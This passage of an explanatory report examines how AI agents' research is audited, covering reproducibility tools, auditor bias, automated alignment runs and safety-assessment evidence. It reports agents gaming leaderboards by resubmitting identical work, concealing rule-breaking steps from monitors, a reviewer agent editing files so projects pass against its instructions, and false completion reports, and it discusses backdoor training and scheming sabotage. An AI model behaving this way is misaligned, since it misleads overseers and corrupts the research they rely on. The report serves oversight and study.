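4. For each claim that needs a run, it writes down what to execute and what output to expect.

*PaperDoctor* (2026), which describes another automated reviewer, gives an example of what a static check can find. A paper on discovering catalysts reported using SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to encode materials as lists of 768 numbers. Nothing in the paper suggested this was wrong, but no file in the repository loaded SciBERT, and three files named a different model, which produces lists of 384 numbers.

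ReAgent's dynamic stage then runs the experiments. One agent plans each run, and another prepares the software, obtains the data and executes the code. The second agent may repair a file path but not change the method. ReAgent saves the commands, settings and output, and repeats the process until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget. Each claim ends up classified as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced.

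The "blocked" label prevents some unfair accusations. One repository listed an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent's run gave 30.66. ReAgent then found that the file supposed to hold the trained model contained a web page. The full procedure could not run, so the lower score, which had looked like a sign of exaggeration, did not refute the reported one.

An auditor also needs to run the right experiment. In another repository, the reported score rose from 99.31 to 99.42. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got 99.42. Codex, which Shen and colleagues tested for comparison, ran a simplified version to save computing power and wrongly concluded that the improvement was unverifiable.

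### Correct numbers from the wrong method

The reported figures reproduced in 33 of the 96 repositories. In eight of those 33, the code did not do what the report described, and rerunning the experiments alone would not have revealed this.

In one case, the report attributed a drop in error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 to propensity-feature augmentation. ReAgent's static stage found that the evaluation code used S-learner augmentation instead. A reader who followed the report would adopt a technique that had not produced the result.

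Reproducing a paper's figures was weak evidence that the code used the reported method. Of the 33 repositories whose figures reproduced, eight (24%) were inconsistent with the reported method, compared with 20 of the other 63 (32%). The overall rate was 29%, so a successful rerun lowers the estimated chance of inconsistency by only five percentage points. ReAgent's static stage caught seven of the eight inconsistent repositories whose figures reproduced.

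Checks that compare a project's records with one another can similarly miss an error that all the records share. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, took small scientific programs that worked correctly and planted errors in their reports, results files and logs. A program that traced every reported number to its source flagged all 49 cases in which the report, results file and log disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all three. A language model that also read the code flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer itself. In one case, it calculated that a value reported as 1,000 should be 1. Two of its 23 findings relied on faulty calculations. Recalculating results this way may also not work for an experiment that trains a large model.

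### What a clean audit is worth

Shen and colleagues don't report how often a repository that passes an audit is inconsistent anyway, but we can calculate it from their figures for the static stage. ReAgent judged 75 of the 96 repositories correctly (78.13%). It caught 23 of the 28 inconsistent repositories (a recall of 82.14%) and passed 52 of the 68 consistent ones, raising false alarms on the other 16. It therefore passed 57 repositories in total, of which 5, or about 9%, were inconsistent.

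ReAgent therefore passed 52 + 5 = 57 repositories as clean, of which 5 were inconsistent. The inconsistent share was about 9%, down from 29% before the audit. The same calculation works for the two systems Shen and colleagues compared with ReAgent, which also used GPT-5.4.

| Auditor | Inconsistent repositories caught (of 28) | False alarms (of 68) | Passed as clean | Inconsistent among those passed |
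|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 57 | 5 (9%) |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 | 2 | 0 |

Codex flagged 68% of the inconsistent repositories and 69% of the consistent ones. The repositories it passed were therefore inconsistent about as often as the whole set, so a pass was no evidence of consistency here.

Static-Audit flagged 94 of the 96 repositories, including every inconsistent one. The two it passed were consistent, but two repositories picked at random would both be consistent about half the time. Shen and colleagues adapted this baseline from a detector that Luo and colleagues built to find flaws such as leaked test data and selective reporting. That detector was not designed to compare claims with code, so the baseline's poor result doesn't show that the detector works poorly at its own task.

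ReAgent's 9% is also uncertain, since 5 cases among 57 give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 19%. The true rate could be higher still if the human auditors missed any cases. They verified candidate problems suggested by three Claude models, then inspected the repositories in which the models had found nothing.

The figure also depends on how common inconsistencies were to begin with. If b is the share of inconsistent repositories before the audit, R the auditor's recall and F the share of consistent repositories it flags, then

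share inconsistent among those passed = b(1 − R) / [b(1 − R) + (1 − b)(1 − F)]

ReAgent flags 82% of inconsistent repositories (R) and 24% of consistent ones (F). If only 10% of a research agent's repositories were inconsistent, about 2.5% of those that passed the check would still be inconsistent. If 60% were, the figure would be about 26%. All of the repositories tested came from AutoSOTA, so a team can't simply apply the 9% to another research agent.

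Even a perfect static audit would show only that the report matches the code, not that the experiment was well designed or that its conclusion is true.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider missed discrepancies more serious than false alarms, since a person can review a false alarm but gets no signal to look at a missed case. ReAgent's results illustrate this. It flagged 39 repositories, of which 23 had real problems. If people carefully review all 39 and clear the 16 false alarms, they then accept 73 repositories, including the 5 inconsistent ones that ReAgent failed to flag.

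False alarms do make an audit less useful, though. With Static-Audit, people would have to review 94 repositories, so the audit would save them almost no work. If they grew used to false alarms and stopped reading carefully, they would dismiss real problems too.

Some false alarms come from how the auditor's task is described. Dong had a model from another developer review programs that each solved one step of a scientific problem. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the model flagged 68.7% of the correct programs over eight readings, sometimes because a program didn't solve the other steps. When the instructions named the step, the model flagged 36.0% of the correct programs, but it also caught fewer of the defective ones, 72.8% instead of 87.7%.

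Other apparent false alarms are correct. In Dong's study of reported results, the model flagged 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be free of errors, and 8 of the 12 objections were to real mistakes Dong had made in preparing the reports. A team should therefore read an auditor's objections before counting them as false alarms.

Language models are also poor at some checks that a short program does well. When Dong planted faults in tables of 120 rows, the model found none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows. In the invented example, 60 of the test prompts also appeared in the training data. A script comparing the two files would find every exact copy, but a model reading them might well find none.

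### When the auditor and the author are the same model

If a team uses the same model to do the research and to audit it, the model may judge its own work too leniently. The evidence for this is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that models' preference for their own output is real but small, varies between models and depends largely on writing style. In one study it covers, 20 models compared answers of equal quality. Eight favored their own answers and nine favored other models'.

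Differences in general strictness can be larger. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three research agents graded 117 agent-written papers. Codex gave the lowest marks to every agent's papers, and Kimi Code gave the highest. Kimi Code gave its own papers an average mark of 5.0, lower than it gave the other two agents' papers.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had models check solutions to science problems for improper shortcuts. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of other models', which suggests it was slightly lenient with its own work. But the other two auditors flagged only 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions, so using either of them instead would have made the audit less strict.

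Shared mistakes are probably a bigger problem than favoritism. If a model misunderstands "held out" when it builds the test file, it may misunderstand the term in the same way when it audits the file. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) expresses this with two equations. One model judges the work during development and another audits it afterward. For a piece of work c, their errors are

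development error: e(c) = b(c) + ε(c)

audit error: α(c) = λb(c) + ξ(c)

Here b is the development judge's systematic bias, and ε and ξ are the parts of the two errors that are unrelated to that bias. The number λ measures how much of the bias the auditor shares. It is 1 if the same model judges in the same way both times, and 0 if the auditor's errors are unrelated to the bias. Using a model from another developer doesn't guarantee that λ is 0, because models from different developers can share a bias. To measure λ, a team needs an independent reference, such as a runnable test, a panel of experts or a set of cases with known answers.

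Repeating an audit with the same model shows how much its mistakes overlap. Dong had a model read 110 defective programs eight times each. The model caught 10.7% of them in a single reading, on average, and 30.0% across all eight. It would have caught about 60% if every reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each defect. Over eight readings, it also flagged 16.0% of correct programs at least once.

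In Dong's study of scientific code, Claude Haiku 4.5 audited programs it had written itself. When the instructions named the step, it caught about 26% of the defective programs over eight readings, while the auditor from another developer caught 72.8%. Haiku also flagged fewer correct programs (18.0% against 36.0%). The two models differ in ability and in how Dong ran them, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the gap comes from Haiku auditing its own work.

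Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pairs of reviews of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated and that contained 150 planted errors. Two Claude reviews in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. On code alone, Claude was the best single reviewer, even though it had written the code. This is weak evidence, because the records of the same-model reviews lack the original output and Song had to exclude one run whose origin was doubtful.

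Using a second developer's model is still a sensible precaution if it costs about the same and is at least as capable. The team should also measure how much its auditor catches, which it can do by planting errors that the auditor did not write. In SciCoQA, GPT-5 found 70.0% of the synthetic discrepancies, which it had created, but only 41.3% of the real ones. The gap was much smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had created none of the synthetic discrepancies. It found 56.4% of those and 46.7% of the real ones.

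## What people found when they inspected automated alignment runs

Most of the audits so far covered general machine-learning research. A few teams have examined agents doing alignment research and found similar omitted steps and unsupported conclusions, as well as agents that tried to raise their score instead of answering the research question. Comparing reports with code may not reveal this last problem, because a report can accurately describe code that was written to raise the score.

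### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study!* (August 2026) describes three runs by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact. In each run, four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of the metric. They submitted their findings as pull requests, each with a hypothesis and a result. The system scored every pull request on a held-out metric and posted the score to a leaderboard. The agents could read one another's work. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred pull requests.

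In the first run, the agents had to teach a model made-up associations, such as one linking the color red, a dog and a triangle. A model that has learned an association can fill in the missing items when shown only some of them. The researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The best score rose steadily.

The team then used what it calls a check-in. It copied an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what its goal was at that moment and whether it would behave differently without a competition. A judge model rated, from 0 to 100, how well the agent's answer and behavior matched the researcher's intent.

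The team looked at the points where this rating dropped. One agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public metric as "uninformative" and was optimizing the held-out score directly. A third had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical configurations in a row. Only an agent's best score counted in the final, so each submission was another chance at a lucky result. At the check-in, this agent said it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

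Suppose the measured sycophancy rate of method M in the invented example varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If an agent submits the same method ten times, the best result will on average be about 3 points better than the method's true rate. With 100 submissions, the gap will be about 5 points. Each result would come from a real run of the code in the report, so every trace link would be correct.

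Arcadia Impact concludes that this gaming did not lower the overall quality of the first run, but it does make the final score less reliable.

The second run went best. The task was to give a model a backdoor that would survive further training. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The first submissions reached the top of the scale, so leaderboard scores could not separate better methods from worse ones. The agents designed harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and ended with a correct and useful result. The team repeated the run with one fewer agent, and it went much the same way.

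The team thinks the agents were free to work on the actual problem because they could not raise the score. The repeat run shows that the behavior was not a fluke, but it doesn't establish the cause, since the three tasks differ in many other ways. A better test would run one task both with and without a score that the agents can raise.

When agents invent tests during a run, the report also has to define each one and record when the agents adopted it, because the original spec describes only the saturated metric.

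### The essay that barely changed

In the third run, the agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions by using it. Language models scored the post, and the agents soon noticed that the same content had received 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. All of them then began resubmitting identical text, hoping for a higher score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed.

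The researchers intervened three times:

- They commented on pull requests and asked the agents to try new things. The agents made slightly larger changes to the wording.
- They changed the weights in the score. The agents worked out that half of it now came from a model that debated the post, ran such debates themselves and concluded that this score was noisy too.
- They supplied a draft that the human researcher had written separately. The agents submitted it and saw that it didn't score well.

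After each intervention, the agents went back to resubmitting. Arcadia Impact attributes this to the agents putting the original instruction to maximize the score ahead of the later requests to do good research. It also suggests that fixing the conclusion in advance may have made matters worse, because the agents may have inferred that misrepresenting results was acceptable.

A second attempt, with a different model, a different number of agents and no interventions, ran for 16 hours instead of 6 and ended the same way. In both attempts, the agents chose the same main piece of evidence, Claude's share of the code changes to Inspect, a framework for testing AI models.

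A simple program could have found the identical resubmissions by comparing hashes. If the system had also averaged the scores of identical texts, resubmitting them would have gained little. Neither measure would have caught the near-identical configurations in the first run.

### Why reading the records was not enough

The whole team had access to the plain-text records of these runs, but there were too many to read comfortably. At ten minutes each, 200 pull requests would take one person about 33 hours to read, twice as long as the run took.

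The agents' writing also became harder to understand as a run went on. In the backdoor run, the title of one late pull request included the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". A reader can guess that the agent was comparing four combinations of two techniques, but "keying" and "meta" were labels from earlier in the run. Requiring agents to keep a glossary might help, though nobody tested this.

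Researchers' expectations led them to miss evidence in two cases. In the first run, the researcher believed the work was good and missed the gaming. In the second attempt at the essay, the researcher had dismissed the whole run and missed some real research. One agent that restarted with a fresh context had stopped resubmitting and begun collecting data from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. It went back to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place.

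Arcadia Impact suspects that using an AI to read the logs doesn't solve this, because researchers ask it to look for what they expect to find. Check-ins help because every agent gets the same questions, whatever the researcher expects.

The answers are still weak evidence, as the team acknowledges, because a model can lie about its goals. The second question may also change the answer, since it hints at the problem it is meant to detect, and the rating itself comes from another model. A low rating is therefore most useful for showing which part of the log someone should read. In the first run, the team could confirm the suspicion by looking at the ten near-identical submissions. A high rating doesn't rule out a problem. To measure how often check-ins miss one, researchers would need runs in which they already know whether there is a problem. The team plans to create some by giving agents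 a hidden research objective.

### Reviewing each method before it runs

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers also competed for scores, but their designers added a review before each experiment. An earlier Anthropic project had shown why such a review might be necessary. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning existing methods.

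One of the agents' best ideas brought no clear gain on a production model. The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The researchers had not predicted these methods, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

In the August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten known alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The target models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

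People chose three to five benchmarks for each failure, and the agents never saw the test examples. The score on one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (best possible score − score before)

In the invented example, method M raises the share of correct answers the model keeps from 60% to 75%. The maximum is 100%, so M closes 15 points of a 40-point gap, or 37.5%.

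The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the improvements across the benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so it is harder to win by improving on only one test, but it can still hide large differences between tests. The best sycophancy method closed 26.4% of the gap overall. In a breakdown of three benchmarks, the winning method closed 67.7% on a test of feedback to users and 33.3% on a test of social sycophancy. If these figures describe the same method, it closed only about 8% on the third test, which covers the model's answers to questions.

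Before training, an agent had to write a "mini-paper" with its reasoning, training objective, data and settings, but no results. The system froze this text and published it with the score. One Claude monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Another compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the mini-paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run. The evaluator scored only the exact version of the code that had been approved.

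This static check takes place before the run, when a mismatch is easy to fix, and it lets a reader criticize an experiment's design without opening the code. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the web version of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study, includes a shortened mini-paper about sycophancy. In it, the agent proposes to train a model on pairs of responses to a user's objection, always preferring the one that keeps the original answer. This shortened description alone raises the worry that the model may learn to refuse valid corrections.

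The mini-paper is a weaker commitment than a registered prediction. In the printed example, the agent expects the effect to carry over to new questions but doesn't predict its size.

### What the automated researchers achieved

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for. Chen and colleagues then tested selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents difficult scenarios, talks to the target model and looks for bad behavior. The trained models did better in almost every comparison, and the methods also worked on larger models.

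The Petri results are the most convincing because the researchers did not use them to choose a method. The top leaderboard score is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is probably too high, for the same reason that resubmitting worked at Arcadia Impact. On deception, where lower scores are safer, the winning method did no better under Petri (5.7) than a method from the middle of the leaderboard (5.4). Both did better than the untrained model (7.5).

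The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures for which people had proposed methods. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven because the human researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing a score.

Results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. A team of agents working on a single test of prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, its winning method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

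The claim about side effects also needs care. Each method had to pass a check on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but Chen and colleagues explain that the check detects only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The score for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but drops in all ten suggest that the methods do make models worse at following instructions.

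After each run, another monitor searched the agents' full records, including their reasoning, for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every flagged case. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), with some cases in more than one category:

- In 26 cases, the agent reran an unchanged method and hoped for a better score.
- In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark.
- In 8, it concealed a rule-breaking step from the reviewer.

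Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

Cheating was therefore much less common than in the essay run, but it took a similar form. The stricter rules, the review before each run and the less subjective scoring may all have helped, but the two studies differ too much to tell which did. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and it may have missed some, as automated auditors of finished papers miss many discrepancies. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't strongly trying to avoid detection, so the result may not hold for agents that are.

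Errors in the descriptions can also carry over into later analysis. To test whether more training data led to better scores, the researchers took the amount of data from the mini-papers, which they could find for 1,449 methods. They found little relationship for most failures, but they warn that the amounts the agents described may differ from what the code loaded.

### Rerunning interpretability studies

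Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior by studying its internal workings. They often claim that a particular set of components, called a circuit, produces a behavior. They can test this by running the model again without the circuit, or with only the circuit. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested MechEvalAgent on interpretability research. This automated reviewer reruns the research instead of only reading about it.

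MechEvalAgent works from a bundle of four items: the plan, the code with its data, a walkthrough that explains how to run the code, and the report. For work by agents, it also receives the instructions that people gave them. It then reviews the project in three parts:

1. It checks whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agree.
2. It runs the code, and a fresh session tries to repeat the experiment without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. A separate agent compares the two sets of results.
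3. It tests whether the finding holds for a new model or new data.

*MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) reports that in an early trial, a research agent claimed to have run ablation studies, in which researchers remove components to see what changes, but the code showed otherwise. An agent also presented non-causal checks as causal evidence.

The 2026 study covered 30 projects. Agents had produced 20 of them, half by replicating known results and half by exploring open questions, and people had written the other 10. These are some of the problems that reviewers found:

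| Project | Report or paper | Code or results |
|---|---|---|
| How a model predicts acronyms (agent) | A correlation of 0.66 | The code used only the first 20 examples; the full dataset gave 0.72 |
| How a model works out who receives an object (agent) | The evidence "strongly supports" the proposed circuit | The circuit alone kept −4.2% of the model's performance |
| How a model recognizes unanswerable questions (agent) | The circuit is important | Removing it had 0.73 times the effect of removing random components |
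| Erasing concepts from a model (people) | Results from probing the model and from attacks on it | The repository contained no code for either experiment |
| How a model handles instructions in several languages (agent) | A component has an effect of 0.13 | The figure came from one translation task, not the average over the full task |

The acronym case shows why the direction of an error matters little for traceability. The full dataset gave a better result than the reported one, so the agent gained nothing by using only 20 examples. But the report didn't mention the smaller sample, so a reader would have attributed the figure to the wrong data. The human reviewer missed this problem, although in the multilingual project only the human reviewer noticed where that project's figure came from.

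Overall, human reviewers found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those, plus 51 that the human reviewers had missed. Of the 138 problems in total, people found 63% and MechEvalAgent found 86%. If all 51 additional problems are real and the two reviews were independent, both probably missed about 15 more (20 × 51 / 67). The true number is likely higher, because problems that are easy for one reviewer to find tend to be easy for the other too.

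The 51 additional problems have only limited confirmation. One person reviewed each project, and all three reviewers had co-written the paper. They rated the automated assessments very highly, but they looked at only one of the three assessments of each project. The count also favored MechEvalAgent, because Bai and colleagues recorded a problem if any of its three assessments found one.

More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem. A single block of code that failed to run was enough to count, and agents often fixed such errors in the next block, so this doesn't mean that 90% of the results were wrong. More worryingly, 23.3% of projects lacked a plan or had not carried out every step of it.

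The full version of MechEvalAgent, which could run the code, agreed with the human reviewers more than 80% of the time. Versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed about 45% of the time on average and raised too many objections. The full version took under 30 minutes to review an agent's project and about an hour to review a human-written one. Human reviewers took 2.2 hours on average.

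The reviewer also needed supervision. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files so that a project would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and used version control to watch for changes. Even then, it occasionally altered its own copy of the code before running it, in which case a successful rerun did not show that the original code worked.

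## How far traceable claims support trust in a safety assessment

A developer usually decides whether to deploy a new model by combining many studies and test results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the model is to be safe. That estimate can be badly wrong even if every claim behind it matches its code and reproduces on a second run.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment without anyone intending it. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents does the research needed to align and assess the next. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their own successors. Scheming agents, which they define as agents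 that covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective, might deliberately sabotage the research. Bowkis and colleagues set that possibility aside and argue that the assessment could also be wrong when the agents have no hidden objective.

### Judgments that are hard to supervise

Some research tasks have clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks that lack clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge, which they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Recognizing a bus in a picture is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people are good at it even if they can't state the rule they use. Judging what an experiment on a small model implies for a more capable one is much harder to supervise.

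A safety assessment depends on at least two such judgments. The first is how much a proxy, such as how honestly a model answers test questions, reveals about the model's alignment. Researchers rely on proxies because they can't safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does. The second is how to combine many results whose uncertainties are related. If people judge this work badly, agents trained on their feedback will learn the same mistakes, and human reviewers will tend to overlook them.

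Human researchers make errors of judgment too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the ether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics recovers from such errors because later experiments expose them, but a developer who relies on an overly optimistic safety assessment might deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

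The argument is mostly theoretical. Bowkis and colleagues cite two examples of current errors. In tests with impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and another finding was that GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. Both models are now out of date. People also caught these errors, so they are weak evidence about errors that nobody catches, which are inherently hard to count.

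### Five reasons agents' errors are harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect reviewers to miss more errors in agents' research than in people's. Traceability helps most with one of them, which is that agents produce more research, so there are more errors in total and reviewers have less time for each result. With trace links, a program can check the source of every number. If someone finds a fault in a scoring script, reviewers can also use the links to find every result that used it. Finding those results will matter more once agents design their own metrics, because a flaw in a metric affects all the research that optimizes for it.

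Optimization pressure is harder to counter. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones judges miss. Links partly help because they let a reviewer check more than the agent's prose. In the invented sycophancy example, an auditor can still read the script and see that it drops half of the training dialogues, which doesn't match the description of method M, however persuasive that description is. But if a developer also trains agents to pass traceability checks, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that those checks miss.

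Agents may also make mistakes that people would be unlikely to think of. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent puts a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, and the file name reveals the test to the model being tested. Traceability again helps in part, because an auditor who thinks of this problem can search every past experiment for similar file names. But comparing the report with the code wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two agree.

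Another reason is that studies by agents are more alike than studies by people, since the agents share weights, training data and training methods. Trace links can reveal only some of what the studies have in common.

Finally, alignment solutions for systems far more capable than people may rest on arguments that people can't follow. Traceability lets a reader find such an argument, but the reader still can't tell whether it is sound.

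Traceability also can't show that a proxy measures alignment. In the invented example, a fully traceable rate on 500 short prompts may still not predict how the model behaves in a long argument. Chen and colleagues describe measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging". METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly. METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

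### Ten reassuring papers

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the problem of combining evidence with ten papers that each suggest a new agent isn't scheming. They give no probabilities, so the ones here are invented. Before reading the papers, a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is unsafe. Each paper is certain to look reassuring if the agent is safe and has a 50% chance of looking reassuring if the agent is unsafe. All ten look reassuring.

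If the papers are independent, an unsafe system would produce this result with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that the system is unsafe is then

(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1%

Now let there be a 10% chance that an assumption shared by all ten papers is false, in which case every paper looks reassuring whether or not the system is safe. An unsafe system then produces ten reassuring papers with probability

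0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

A safe system is still certain to produce them, so the chance that the system is unsafe is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9%. This is roughly ninety times the first estimate, even though no paper contains a mistake in its data, code or numbers.

| Invented evidence, all of it reassuring | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Ten independent papers | 0.1% |
| Ten papers with a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false | 9.2% |
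| Twenty papers with the same 10% chance | 9.1% |
| Ten papers with the 10% chance, plus one paper that doesn't rely on the assumption | 4.8% |
| Ten papers with a 1% chance that the shared assumption is false | 1.1% |

Ten more papers of the same kind barely change the estimate, but one paper that avoids the shared assumption nearly halves it. Testing the assumption until the chance that it is false falls to 1% lowers the estimate even further. A developer whose agents can write hundreds of similar papers should therefore use some of that effort to find out which assumptions the papers share.

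The 9% figure also assumes that a safe system always produces reassuring papers, but real experiments are noisier. If each paper has an 80% chance of looking reassuring when the system is safe and a 40% chance when it is unsafe, a reassuring paper is still twice as likely from a safe system. But a safe system would then produce ten reassuring papers out of ten only about 11% of the time. A perfect record therefore suggests that something is wrong with the papers, and it raises the chance that the shared assumption is false from 10% to 67%. If the assumption is false, the papers are not evidence either way, so the chance that the system is unsafe is about half of 67%, or 34%.

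Ten reassuring papers are stronger evidence of safety if only ten studies were run than if fifteen were run and the other five were discouraging. This is another reason to keep the records of discouraging studies.

### What trace links can show about shared assumptions

If each paper links to its data, code and models, a program can list the papers that depend on each item. In the invented case, the developer might find from this list that seven of the ten papers used the same scoring script. As a precaution, the developer could count those seven as one paper until someone rescores them with a separately written script. The evidence would then count as four independent papers, and the chance that the system is unsafe would be 1/17, or about 6%.

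The same search can find shared test prompts, a shared base model, or a judge model that graded the answers in every study. A shared judge deserves particular attention because one bias in it could make unrelated experiments look reassuring. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from safety engineering, in which engineers draw a network of the evidence and its dependencies and use it to calculate probabilities. Trace links could supply the part of that network that concerns files and models.

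Links from claims to code can't reveal every assumption that papers share, because some assumptions aren't in any file. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume a particular theory of agents' behavior. The papers could use different data, code and judge models, so every link would make them look independent. A link can record that one model wrote all ten papers, but not which misconceptions the model brought to them. Links also can't show the biases that human reviewers share.

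Comparing papers two at a time may also miss dependencies, since a group of papers can depend on one another even when no pair does. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. Several papers might reasonably assume that a model can't influence its own training. If a later model learns to do so, their conclusions all fail together, even though nobody has changed the papers or their links. Listing the assumptions in each spec would help with the ones the researchers have noticed.

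A developer could avoid some of this by relying on a few key papers instead of hundreds. But if an agent picks the papers, the developer has to trust the agent's judgment about which ones matter.

### What outsiders could check at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, is a safety assessment whose section on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, so a reader can trace the conclusion to the statements that support it. Claim 3, for example, is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", and four narrower claims support it. In two of them, Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely", based on experience with earlier models and on its alignment tests. In the other two, it concludes that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", based on experiments with deliberately adversarial training and on how it trained the new models.

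Moving from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" is like combining the ten papers, and it is justified only to the extent that the four claims could fail independently. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If they do, the alignment tests are less informative. The experience with earlier models may be less informative too, since it presumably came partly from similar tests. Numbering the claims makes this possible overlap easy to see but doesn't measure its size.

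Three METR researchers reviewed a section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence as Anthropic described it, but they could not trace a claim in the report to the experiment, code or logs behind it.

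The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Members of the public could check even less than the reviewers could. Examples that Anthropic included only in the internal version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

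METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on the private report and extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A claim can agree with its source and still mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. An auditor comparing the public sentence with that number would find no mismatch, but "about 2" would have told readers more.

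METR also discloses that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's own study of the speedup had several plausible interpretations, so other readers might have reached different conclusions from it. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Publishing evidence about how a company does its research does carry that risk, so even perfect internal records may help outsiders very little.

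Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that outsiders can judge the risk themselves and tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the company. METR did not fully meet this standard in its own investigation of a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, so readers could follow the reasoning but couldn't rerun the analysis.

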